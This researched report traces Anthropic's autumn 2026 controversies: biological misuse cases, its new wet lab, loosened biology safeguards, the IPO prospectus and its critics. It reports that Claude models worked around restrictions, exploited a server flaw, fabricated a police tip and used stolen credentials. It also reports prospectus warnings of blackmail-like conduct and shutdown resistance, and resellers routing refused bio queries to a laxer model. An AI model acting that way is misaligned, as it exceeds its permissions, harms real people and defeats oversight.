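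Other critics thought the call for a slowdown served Anthropic's own interests. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The charge is one of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. Large labs can afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can, and a limit on progress could keep today's leaders ahead. Primack observed that anyone who believed the charge would probably want to buy Anthropic's shares.

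Amodei had anticipated the accusation, writing that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. This addresses doubts about his consistency, but not the economic point. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics feared.

A better reply is that the rules would apply to Anthropic too. Heck's proposed law would let the government block the most advanced models, and Anthropic was one of the few companies that made them. Lawmakers could also exempt smaller developers, as the kill-switch bill did. That exemption would not help a large company that gives its models away, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The same rule can make AI safer and protect the leading companies, so Anthropic's commercial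 interest in regulation is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, but it doesn't prove that the danger is invented.

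## 10 September to early October 2026: scrutiny of Anthropic's biology laboratory

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how people had abused Claude since December 2025. In five cases, scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. On 18 September, TechCrunch and Reuters reported that Anthropic was running its own biology laboratory. Geo News published the Reuters story as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026).

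### The five cases

In two of the cases, researchers were working on changes that could make viruses more dangerous. In a third, a scientist had Claude draft a grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system. In the last two, researchers were studying or redesigning toxins on computers, mostly to develop medicines. All five involved dual-use research, meaning the same knowledge could help someone make a treatment or a weapon.

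The users were in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they got around its restrictions through resellers or through American servers that hid their location. Anthropic banned their accounts and adjusted its safeguards. In the first case it also informed governments and other AI labs. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and said it was not claiming that they had intended harm.

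The safeguards had mixed results. In the first case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the request that started the investigation. But the people who ran the reselling platform returned within days of being banned and built a system, with Claude writing much of the code, that sent questions Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. In the second case, classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. In the other three, the work went ahead largely unhindered. The classifiers were not meant to block the toxin research, because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

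The headlines could therefore have left readers too alarmed about the users and too reassured about the safeguards. CNN titled McPhillips's story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and The New York Times used a similar headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

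Reuters noted some scepticism about the findings. Outside biosecurity experts could not easily confirm or refute them because Anthropic had left out the names and many of the technical details. The omissions were reasonable, since publishing this information could have helped somebody repeat the work or exposed the scientists to harm, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous each project was.

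Four of the five cases date from May, before Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, but it did not publish them until September. Nothing suggests that it held them back because of the offering. It had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025, and it had told governments about the first case when it closed that investigation.

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot reliably tell a well-meaning expert from a dangerous one, because both may ask the same question. It decided that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" was to offer them to users it had checked.

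### What Anthropic confirmed about the lab

A wet lab is a laboratory for physical experiments rather than computer-based research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes it as a place where scientists test "chemicals, drugs, and other biological substances". Outside firms had done the testing for the protein design project.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, confirmed in a Reuters interview on 15 September that the company now had a wet lab. Two people familiar with the matter said it was in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams said that Anthropic, like most biotech companies, did some experiments itself and gave others to partners. He said that doing some of the work in-house saved a lot of time, and that life sciences was already one of Anthropic's biggest areas of investment in staff and resources.

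A spokesperson later told Reuters that the lab was not for drug discovery specifically, and declined to say more. Anthropic also declined to give TechCrunch details of the lab's work or say how many months it had been open, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

Anthropic answered some of these questions on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), which introduced the lab and its first result. The group had formed in the spring to do basic research. Claude would search DNA data for unknown families of proteins and generate hypotheses about them, which scientists would then test in the laboratory. Anthropic later reported another such finding, the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes, the group of simple organisms that includes bacteria.

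*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes Anthropic's partnerships with six organisations and its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It is unclear how much of that work the lab does. The phrase "not for drug discovery specifically" could mean that it does none, or that it does some along with other research.

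### Was the lab a secret?

The Scientist, a life sciences magazine, reported that Anthropic had been "quietly operating the lab since the spring", a phrase that Bot Mutiny repeated. Most people, including most potential investors, first heard about the lab from reporters.

People who followed the biotech industry had more warning. In May, Kauderer-Abrams spoke at a biotech conference, and the organiser published a report headlined *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big on Drug Discovery* (SynBioBeta, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced its drug discovery plans at an event it streamed online. The trade publication R&D World covered the event under the subheading "Anthropic is now a drug hunter". Anthropic had also advertised jobs for people with laboratory skills.

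So Anthropic had not hidden its interest in laboratory biology, but it had said little about what the lab was doing or how it kept the work safe. Biotech companies often do the same to protect their research from competitors. The 23 September post included a video and scientific results that probably took more than five days to prepare, so Anthropic may well have been planning to announce the lab anyway. The stronger complaint is that a company asking the public to trust it with dangerous technology should have explained its safety arrangements when the lab opened.

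### Biosafety and outside oversight

American health agencies define four biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory should take with different organisms. Level 1 is for microbes not known to consistently make healthy adults ill. Scientists can handle them on an open bench with basic precautions, as students do in a teaching lab. Level 2 is for agents that can cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as salmonella. It requires trained staff, restricted access during work, and an enclosed cabinet for procedures that might produce splashes or airborne droplets. Levels 3 and 4 cover the agents of more serious diseases, such as tuberculosis and Ebola.

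Anthropic wrote that its lab works only at levels 1 and 2 and does "not handle pathogens that can infect humans". The second condition is stricter than level 2 requires. A lab that meets it may still need level 2 precautions for other materials, such as human cells that might carry an undetected virus. The enzyme Anthropic announced that day came from viruses that infect bacteria, not people. If the company keeps to these conditions, a dangerous human virus cannot escape from the lab and start an epidemic.

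This assurance has two gaps. First, the conditions that Bot Mutiny quoted do not cover toxins, which are not pathogens. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, but they can still poison someone, and two of the five cases in Anthropic's own misuse report involved them. Second, the conditions apply to Anthropic's own lab, but Kauderer-Abrams said that outside partners do some of the company's experiments. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done dangerous work with toxins or through partners, but it could close both gaps by extending its published conditions.

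Bot Mutiny also found that the post named no outside body overseeing the lab. A common example is an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews planned experiments and includes members from outside the organisation. Anthropic may have one but not have mentioned it.

American law probably does not require Anthropic's laboratory to have a biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health requires one at institutions that receive its money for research with engineered DNA. Privately funded companies can follow the NIH rules voluntarily, and some places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, make them compulsory. The government's manual on biosafety levels is guidance, though agencies that fund research can make it a condition of a grant. Any laboratory that holds certain especially dangerous pathogens, or more than a set amount of certain toxins, must register with the federal government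 and accept inspections. Workplace safety law also applies to private employers. A private lab that handles only low-risk organisms can therefore operate legally with little outside review of its experiments.

The lack of a named overseer is more awkward for Anthropic than for an ordinary biotech company because Amodei had called on 12 September for outside evaluators inside the frontier labs. Eleven days later, Anthropic offered the public only its own assurances about the biology lab. A lab at biosafety levels 1 and 2 poses much smaller risks than a frontier model and does not need the same scrutiny. But a biosafety committee with outside members would be a very small burden on Anthropic, and publishing its minutes would answer most of this objection.

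### Experiments run by Claude

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic wanted to find out how far Claude could direct robots in experiments "with limited human intervention". This was a worry after the summer's break-ins because an agent that behaved as recklessly in a laboratory could misuse physical materials as well as data.

Anthropic wrote on 23 September that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists", so Claude's role was to analyse data and suggest what to test. The headline of Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) could suggest that Claude was already running the laboratory, but Kauderer-Abrams said that the use of AI to automate lab work was in its "very early innings". A spokesperson told Reuters that human oversight was essential for safety.

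These statements are consistent if Anthropic planned to use the robots later. The objection would then be about future experiments, and whether it is valid would depend on details Anthropic had not given Reuters, such as which steps a person would have to approve. A scientist who does an experiment by hand has many chances to notice a problem, but a human supervisor might see only a summary if Claude both designs the experiment and directs the robot.

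The lab's biosafety level limits the harm a mistake could do as long as the lab stocks only low-risk materials. To do more harm, an agent would need to obtain something more dangerous, most likely by ordering it. In the summer's tests, Claude tried to get outside resources when it needed them for a task. A sensible rule would require a person's approval before any agent in the lab buys biological materials.

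### Easier access for vetted scientists

Some people also accused Anthropic of relaxing its safeguards against biological misuse. They conflated two changes, one for the public and one for a small number of scientists.

When someone asks Claude Fable a biology question that its classifiers flag as risky, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. On 7 August the company changed the classifiers' rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The change relaxed the safeguards for everyone, but the figure does not measure how much danger the change added. Most people who ask about biology are students, patients or scientists, so a classifier that flags too much will mostly flag harmless questions. No longer flagging those questions would sharply reduce fallbacks and help few dangerous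 users.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic planned to solve this by giving vetted researchers wider access. On 27 August, its *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was setting up this access with the US government.

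The result was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which deliberately relaxes the biology safeguards on Anthropic's models for approved researchers. The classifiers stay on for everyone else. According to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, the programme was open only by invitation in early September, so it existed before the news about the lab came out.

OpenAI also offers less restricted models to selected institutions, through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. In January, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, had set out a system of controlled access. Its support for the general idea does not show that Anthropic checks people well.

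Anthropic's own cases show how hard that vetting will be. The users were working scientists, and at least one had what the company called a credible institutional context. Anthropic also cited the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest scientist could pass every character check while unknowingly helping a weapons programme. A good vetting programme would have to examine the institution and the work itself, and keep records that investigators could search later. Anthropic wrote that it needed both kinds of information, and that it had learned from the first case that people would try to avoid detection by using services that keep no data.

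An earlier lapse is more concerning than the new programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its figures from one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had this unfiltered access. Vaccine researchers may need unfiltered help with biology, but contractors don't need it to rate chatbot answers. The lapse shows that vetted access can spread far beyond the people who need it if nobody checks who is using it.

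Some biologists had the opposite complaint, that the restrictions were too strict. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, argued that people who work on biosecurity do not understand biology well enough to regulate it. Researchers whose ordinary questions went to a weaker model had a fair grievance, and the August change and the access programme were both attempts to address it. But experts who want fewer restrictions find it as hard as Anthropic does to prove which users are harmless.

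### Teaching Claude more biology

Reuters reported on the lab alongside warnings that Anthropic and its staff had issued in the previous two weeks, including the misuse report. Many readers thought a new laboratory for AI-driven biology looked like the opposite of caution.

Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic wanted to improve its models in ways that would speed up the development of medicines, and to be careful about how it released them. The company was "always balancing these things", he said. He saw the life sciences as by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. The subject was also personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure became available.

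This answers the charge of hypocrisy well. A person can believe both that AI will cure diseases and that it will make biological weapons easier to build. The misuse report was largely about why those two effects are hard to separate. The lab's basic research on harmless organisms is also very different from the virus experiments in that report.

It is a weaker answer to the practical worry, because Anthropic does more in biology than use finished models. Anthropic says its science team builds evaluations that help improve Claude's performance on scientific tasks, and in October it wrote that its drug partnerships had taught it how Claude would need to improve. A model that gets better at planning experiments for a medicine will often get better at planning dangerous ones too. Safety then depends on the controls around the model, and Anthropic had just reported that determined users could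 return within days of a ban.

Anthropic could reply that other developers will build such models whatever it does. OpenAI had already released GPT-Rosalind, a model made for biology. This reply applies Anthropic's founding argument to biology and has the same weakness.

### Credit for the enzyme

The lab's first announced result led to a separate argument. Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents, searching large DNA databases, had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) explained that the system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Repeated stretches of DNA near the enzyme's gene resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin,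 2026) reported that one agent had spotted the repeats by eye.

A biologist from a team in Copenhagen then said that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) named him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested when it wrote that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

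Two groups can make the same discovery independently, especially when both search public databases. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude could not have contributed to the result, though the team may still deserve credit for reaching it first. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, because only the company has the training records and the full history of the search. An independent review of those records could settle most of the dispute.

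The dispute could affect Anthropic's business, though it has little to do with biosafety. The company wants drug makers and universities to use Claude for unpublished research, and they will be less willing if they suspect that Anthropic's own scientists might benefit from what they type.

### How the lab became part of the IPO story

Reuters connected the lab to the offering in its first report, noting that Anthropic was preparing an IPO to raise more money for AI development. WDBO, a Florida radio station, had already mentioned the planned offering and Coxon's resignation in its coverage of the misuse report. On 20 September the conservative commentary site Legal Insurrection also linked the lab to the IPO.

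Axios published its report four days before the lab became public knowledge, so the "safety uproar" in its headline did not include the lab. Primack's sources could not have considered public reaction to the lab when they said that the listing was likely to go ahead.

Anthropic's biology work has only a loose financial connection to its plans to go public. Biology is one of the company's largest areas of investment, so some of the money from an IPO would probably support it. According to media reports, Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a small drug-technology company it bought in April, which is less than it pays SpaceX for two weeks of computing. Drug development takes many years and usually fails, so Anthropic's own medicines were unlikely to produce much of the 2028 revenue on which bankers were basing the valuation. Sales of Claude to drug companies could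 bring in revenue sooner.

One of Reuters' sources suggested a different reason for the hurry, which was that Anthropic wanted to make progress on neglected diseases before its staff and the public stopped believing that AI was worth the lost jobs and possible deaths. This motive would apply to a private company as much as to a listed one, although a company about to sell shares has an extra reason to want a hopeful story.

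Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had opened the lab, kept quiet about it or loosened its biology safeguards to help the offering. The lab was running months before the September controversies. Two news organisations revealed it to the public more than five weeks before the prospectus appeared, and Anthropic disclosed its biosafety levels in a blog post that securities law did not require.

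## October and November 2026: the prospectus, the listing and the critics

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents involving Claude, some on the websites of American government agencies. It made its prospectus public on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November, and the shares began trading the next day. The sale raised more than any earlier IPO, although it came later and at a lower valuation than the summer's reports had predicted.

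### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

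The case with the most public detail happened in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running an automated test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect tips about killings. According to AP's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out the site's tip form as if it might have information about one of the murders.

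The tip went into the site's spam, and investigators never received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, told them on 7 October and met them the following day. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to detect the submission and another nine to notify the police.

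In September, Anthropic had reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. A false tip in a spam folder is less serious than a break-in, so it does not contradict that finding. But the search either did not cover the Philadelphia test or did not flag the tip as worth reporting.

Anthropic attributed most of the new cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This explains the Philadelphia case less well, because no account mentions an obstacle there. The test's design was as much at fault as the model, since Claude was doing roughly what the test asked on a page where that could have misled a murder investigation.

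In response, Anthropic shut down the automated process behind the false tip, added a validation step to future tests and began changing Claude's training. It also turned off live internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders could check few of the details. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies.

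A second report followed on 23 October, three days before the prospectus. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the British government's test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the test's 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic published two unflattering reports close to the filing, which counts against the suspicion that it was keeping quiet about safety to protect its offering. A less generous explanation is that a company about to become liable for its prospectus has good reason to disclose known problems first. Nothing published shows which consideration mattered more.

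### The warnings in the prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that risk factors filled more than 90 pages of the prospectus, about a third of it. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could try to manipulate people. It said that models were getting better at circumventing oversight and might work on their own faster than human reviewers could follow. It also said that AI models, including Claude, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had attempted to resist being shut down.

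Anthropic also told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. In a passage quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it gave no assurance that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict or that nobody would get around the restrictions.

In September, the newsletter State of AI had expected Anthropic to describe catastrophic risk as a matter of regulation, reputation and legal liability. The company was more direct, but the passages reporters quoted contain no probability or date. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had given both in September. The passage in NPR's article also adds the condition "if not developed and deployed responsibly".

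Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own scientists had posted on X seven weeks earlier.

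The warnings about competition may matter more in practice. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depended largely on having the best frontier models. It also warned that their abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Jacob Coxon made a similar argument when he resigned, although a risk factor describes what might happen and is not an admission that it has.

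Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. In June, Anthropic had cited recursive self-improvement as a reason for the world to have the option of a pause.

The prospectus disclosed the four break-ins that Claude models had carried out during hacking tests. Anthropic had already published its findings on all four by 9 September. In the break-in Mills describes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic repeated its conclusion that the models had not pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

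Neither Mills's examples nor Mowshowitz's ten main points include Coxon's resignation or the biology laboratory. The prospectus is long, so it may mention both even though neither reader picked them out as important. Mowshowitz did title one part of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation among the other risks.

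Chakravorti (2026) made a different complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. He argued that the investor prospectus came out of the railway manias and that AI needed a second prospectus to cover those other risks. The imbalance follows from securities law, which requires companies to disclose what matters to a buyer of shares. Anthropic's Risk Reports already do part of what he wanted, but the company publishes them under a policy that it can change.

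### Safety as a selling point

On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal status as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". In the same paragraph, it reminds buyers that directors must weigh more than stockholders' financial interests. Customers might take this as a promise of careful work, but it is also a warning to shareholders that the board may legally accept lower profits.

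Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had given the second message too little weight. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission but also to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". He thought it was downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that investors would want to know about those costs if the company meant to bear them.

The clearest example is pacing, Amodei's September proposal that labs take longer to make their models safe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in the filing that it would bring in outside evaluators, but considered the rest of the proposal useless unless the whole industry took part. This position was consistent with Amodei's essay.

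Amodei promised more on the morning of the listing. Before ringing the Nasdaq's opening bell, he said that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. As NPR quotes it, this promise did not depend on what other labs did.

If a rival were about to overtake Anthropic while Anthropic's next model still needed months of testing, the spoken promise would require the company to wait, but the position Mowshowitz found in the filing would not. If Anthropic did wait and the delay proved expensive, investors could object that the prospectus had not led them to expect it.

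### Founders, employees and the Trust

The prospectus also set out who would control the company. Anthropic has several classes of stock with very different voting rights:

- **Class A** is what the public bought. Each share has one vote.
- **Class N**, which mostly belongs to strategic business partners, generally has no vote.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the board.
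- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company formed by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. NPR reports that the Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director whom the founders oppose. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from some requirements for independent directors.

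Anthropic's new shareholders have little power over board elections, which weakens the argument that an IPO pushes a board to put stockholders first. They can still sue, however, or lower the share price by selling.

The Trust is supposed to restrain the founders, but NPR reports that all seven co-founders can dissolve it if a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

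Unanimity is a serious obstacle, since any one of the seven could save the Trust by refusing. But each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the employees own shares too. In Tallarita's example, only the trustees, who would be defending the delay, have no money at stake.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the co-founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and that Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. These pledges make personal greed a less likely motive, but the founders still have an interest in a high share price because a lower price reduces how much they can give.

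Mowshowitz expects the Trust to end up running Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

### The terms of the sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set. It also increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Existing holders supplied about 24 million of those shares, and the company sold the rest. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors.

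The offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the previous record, set by SpaceX in June, at $75 billion. In September, Fortune had reported SpaceX's total as $85 billion, which may include extra shares the banks sold after the initial offering.

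Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The shares closed that day at $97.17, about 17% above the $83 offer price, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.76 trillion. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, so people who had bought at the offer price were losing money.

### Why the listing was later and smaller than predicted

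In early September, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to publish the prospectus late that month and finish the listing shortly before the elections on 3 November. The prospectus came out about a month later than planned, and trading began 16 days after the elections. Bettors had also expected an earlier listing. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) recorded that on 6 September the prediction market Polymarket gave an 88.5% chance of a listing by the end of October, and a chance of about 60% that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

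The reports on the pricing do not explain the extra weeks. Possible reasons include more trouble with the credit line that had contributed to an earlier delay, questions from the SEC, or a wish to avoid the elections, but these are guesses.

Anthropic had never adopted the $2 trillion valuation, and its growth slowed after the summer. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, after revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. He thought customers had disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that OpenAI's Astra had impressed people. But prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% on the revenue news, because traders already knew about the company's difficulties.

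Markets had also become less favourable. *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) mentions volatile technology shares and growing concern about an AI bubble. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just left his job, though he soon returned. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that even a $1.5 trillion valuation was "too rich for our tastes". That valuation was about eight times the revenue Anthropic reportedly expected in 2028, compared with about ten times at $2 trillion.

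Safety concerns might have affected the share price through regulation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, wrote that some investors were nervous about a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress and about growing public hostility to AI. She did not say that either had lowered the price, and Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a higher price than it had first asked. The evidence does not show that the safety controversies delayed the listing or reduced its value, but it does not rule out a small effect.

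### The Axios forecast against the record

Dan Primack's Axios article of 14 September contained several separate claims and arguments, and they fared differently.

| Primack's claim or argument | The record by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was still likely to go public in 2026. | Correct. |
| It had decided to list on the Nasdaq. | Correct. |
| The uproar would not slow the IPO. | Unproven. The listing was about three weeks later than Reuters had reported, for reasons that remain unclear. |
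| Investors' fear of missing out had not changed. | Well supported by the larger offering and the higher price, though the shares fell soon afterwards. |
| Existing models could still bring in a great deal of revenue. | Too early to judge. Revenue kept growing, but more slowly, and Anthropic kept releasing new models. |
| Pacing could reduce spending on computing. | No sign of this. Anthropic reported enormous commitments. |
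| Anthropic could not stay out of the capital markets for long. | Plausible, but it did not need money that month. |
| A major fall in AI shares could change its plans. | Not really tested. Markets were unsettled, and Anthropic went ahead. |
| Going public would make it more transparent. | True of its finances and ownership. The break-ins it disclosed were already public. |

The need for money is the easiest of these to check against figures. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and had taken in more cash than it spent during the first half of the year. Ortutay reported that the company owed $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months. On those figures, Anthropic could have waited well into 2027 to go public, though perhaps with less bargaining power over its next contracts.

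Anthropic's longer-term commitments were far larger. Mills gives the total for computing as $750 billion, Mowshowitz as roughly $800 billion and Ortutay, three weeks later, as $900 billion for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic may have signed new contracts between those reports, or the three may have counted different things. Anthropic could not plausibly have had enough cash on hand to cover any of these totals, so Primack was right about the longer term.

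These contracts may do more than the new shareholders to stop Anthropic from slowing down. The founders can outvote public shareholders on most matters, but the company must still pay what it owes. Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and put the company's access to computing at risk. If Anthropic held back a model for a year, it would still have to pay for the data centres. Most of this pressure would exist even if the company had stayed private, and the money from the IPO relieves some of it.

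### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to create self-improving AI, although the company has warned that such systems could escape human control and leave too much power in too few hands. It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public. It says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The signers concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and rejected its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The introduction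 accuses Anthropic's rivals of joining the same race, but singles out Anthropic for portraying itself as a safety company.

The signers had little else in common. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies Verdon with e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

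Such a broad group could accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy without agreeing on what it should do. Soares wants development to stop, while an accelerationist is more likely to object to Anthropic's support for regulation. Several signers run technology companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike the rules Anthropic favours. The long list shows that Anthropic had many kinds of critics, but it adds no evidence for the individual charges.

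The charge about self-improving AI has the best support. Anthropic itself published the warning in June, and by Mowshowitz's account it told investors in October that the same technology was central to its business. Anthropic's founding argument answers the accusation of recklessness only if the company is more careful than its rivals and can make the outcome safer by developing the technology first.

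The complaint about weakened pledges is partly right. In February, Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, but it announced the change in a public post and gave its reasons, so it is unfair to say it did this "quietly". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, did promote a "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage, but the company also gave investors 90 pages of warnings, which makes it hard to argue that the branding hid the dangers from them. The accusation of self-serving lobbying has the same weakness as in September, since the rules Anthropic wanted would also restrict its own most advanced models.

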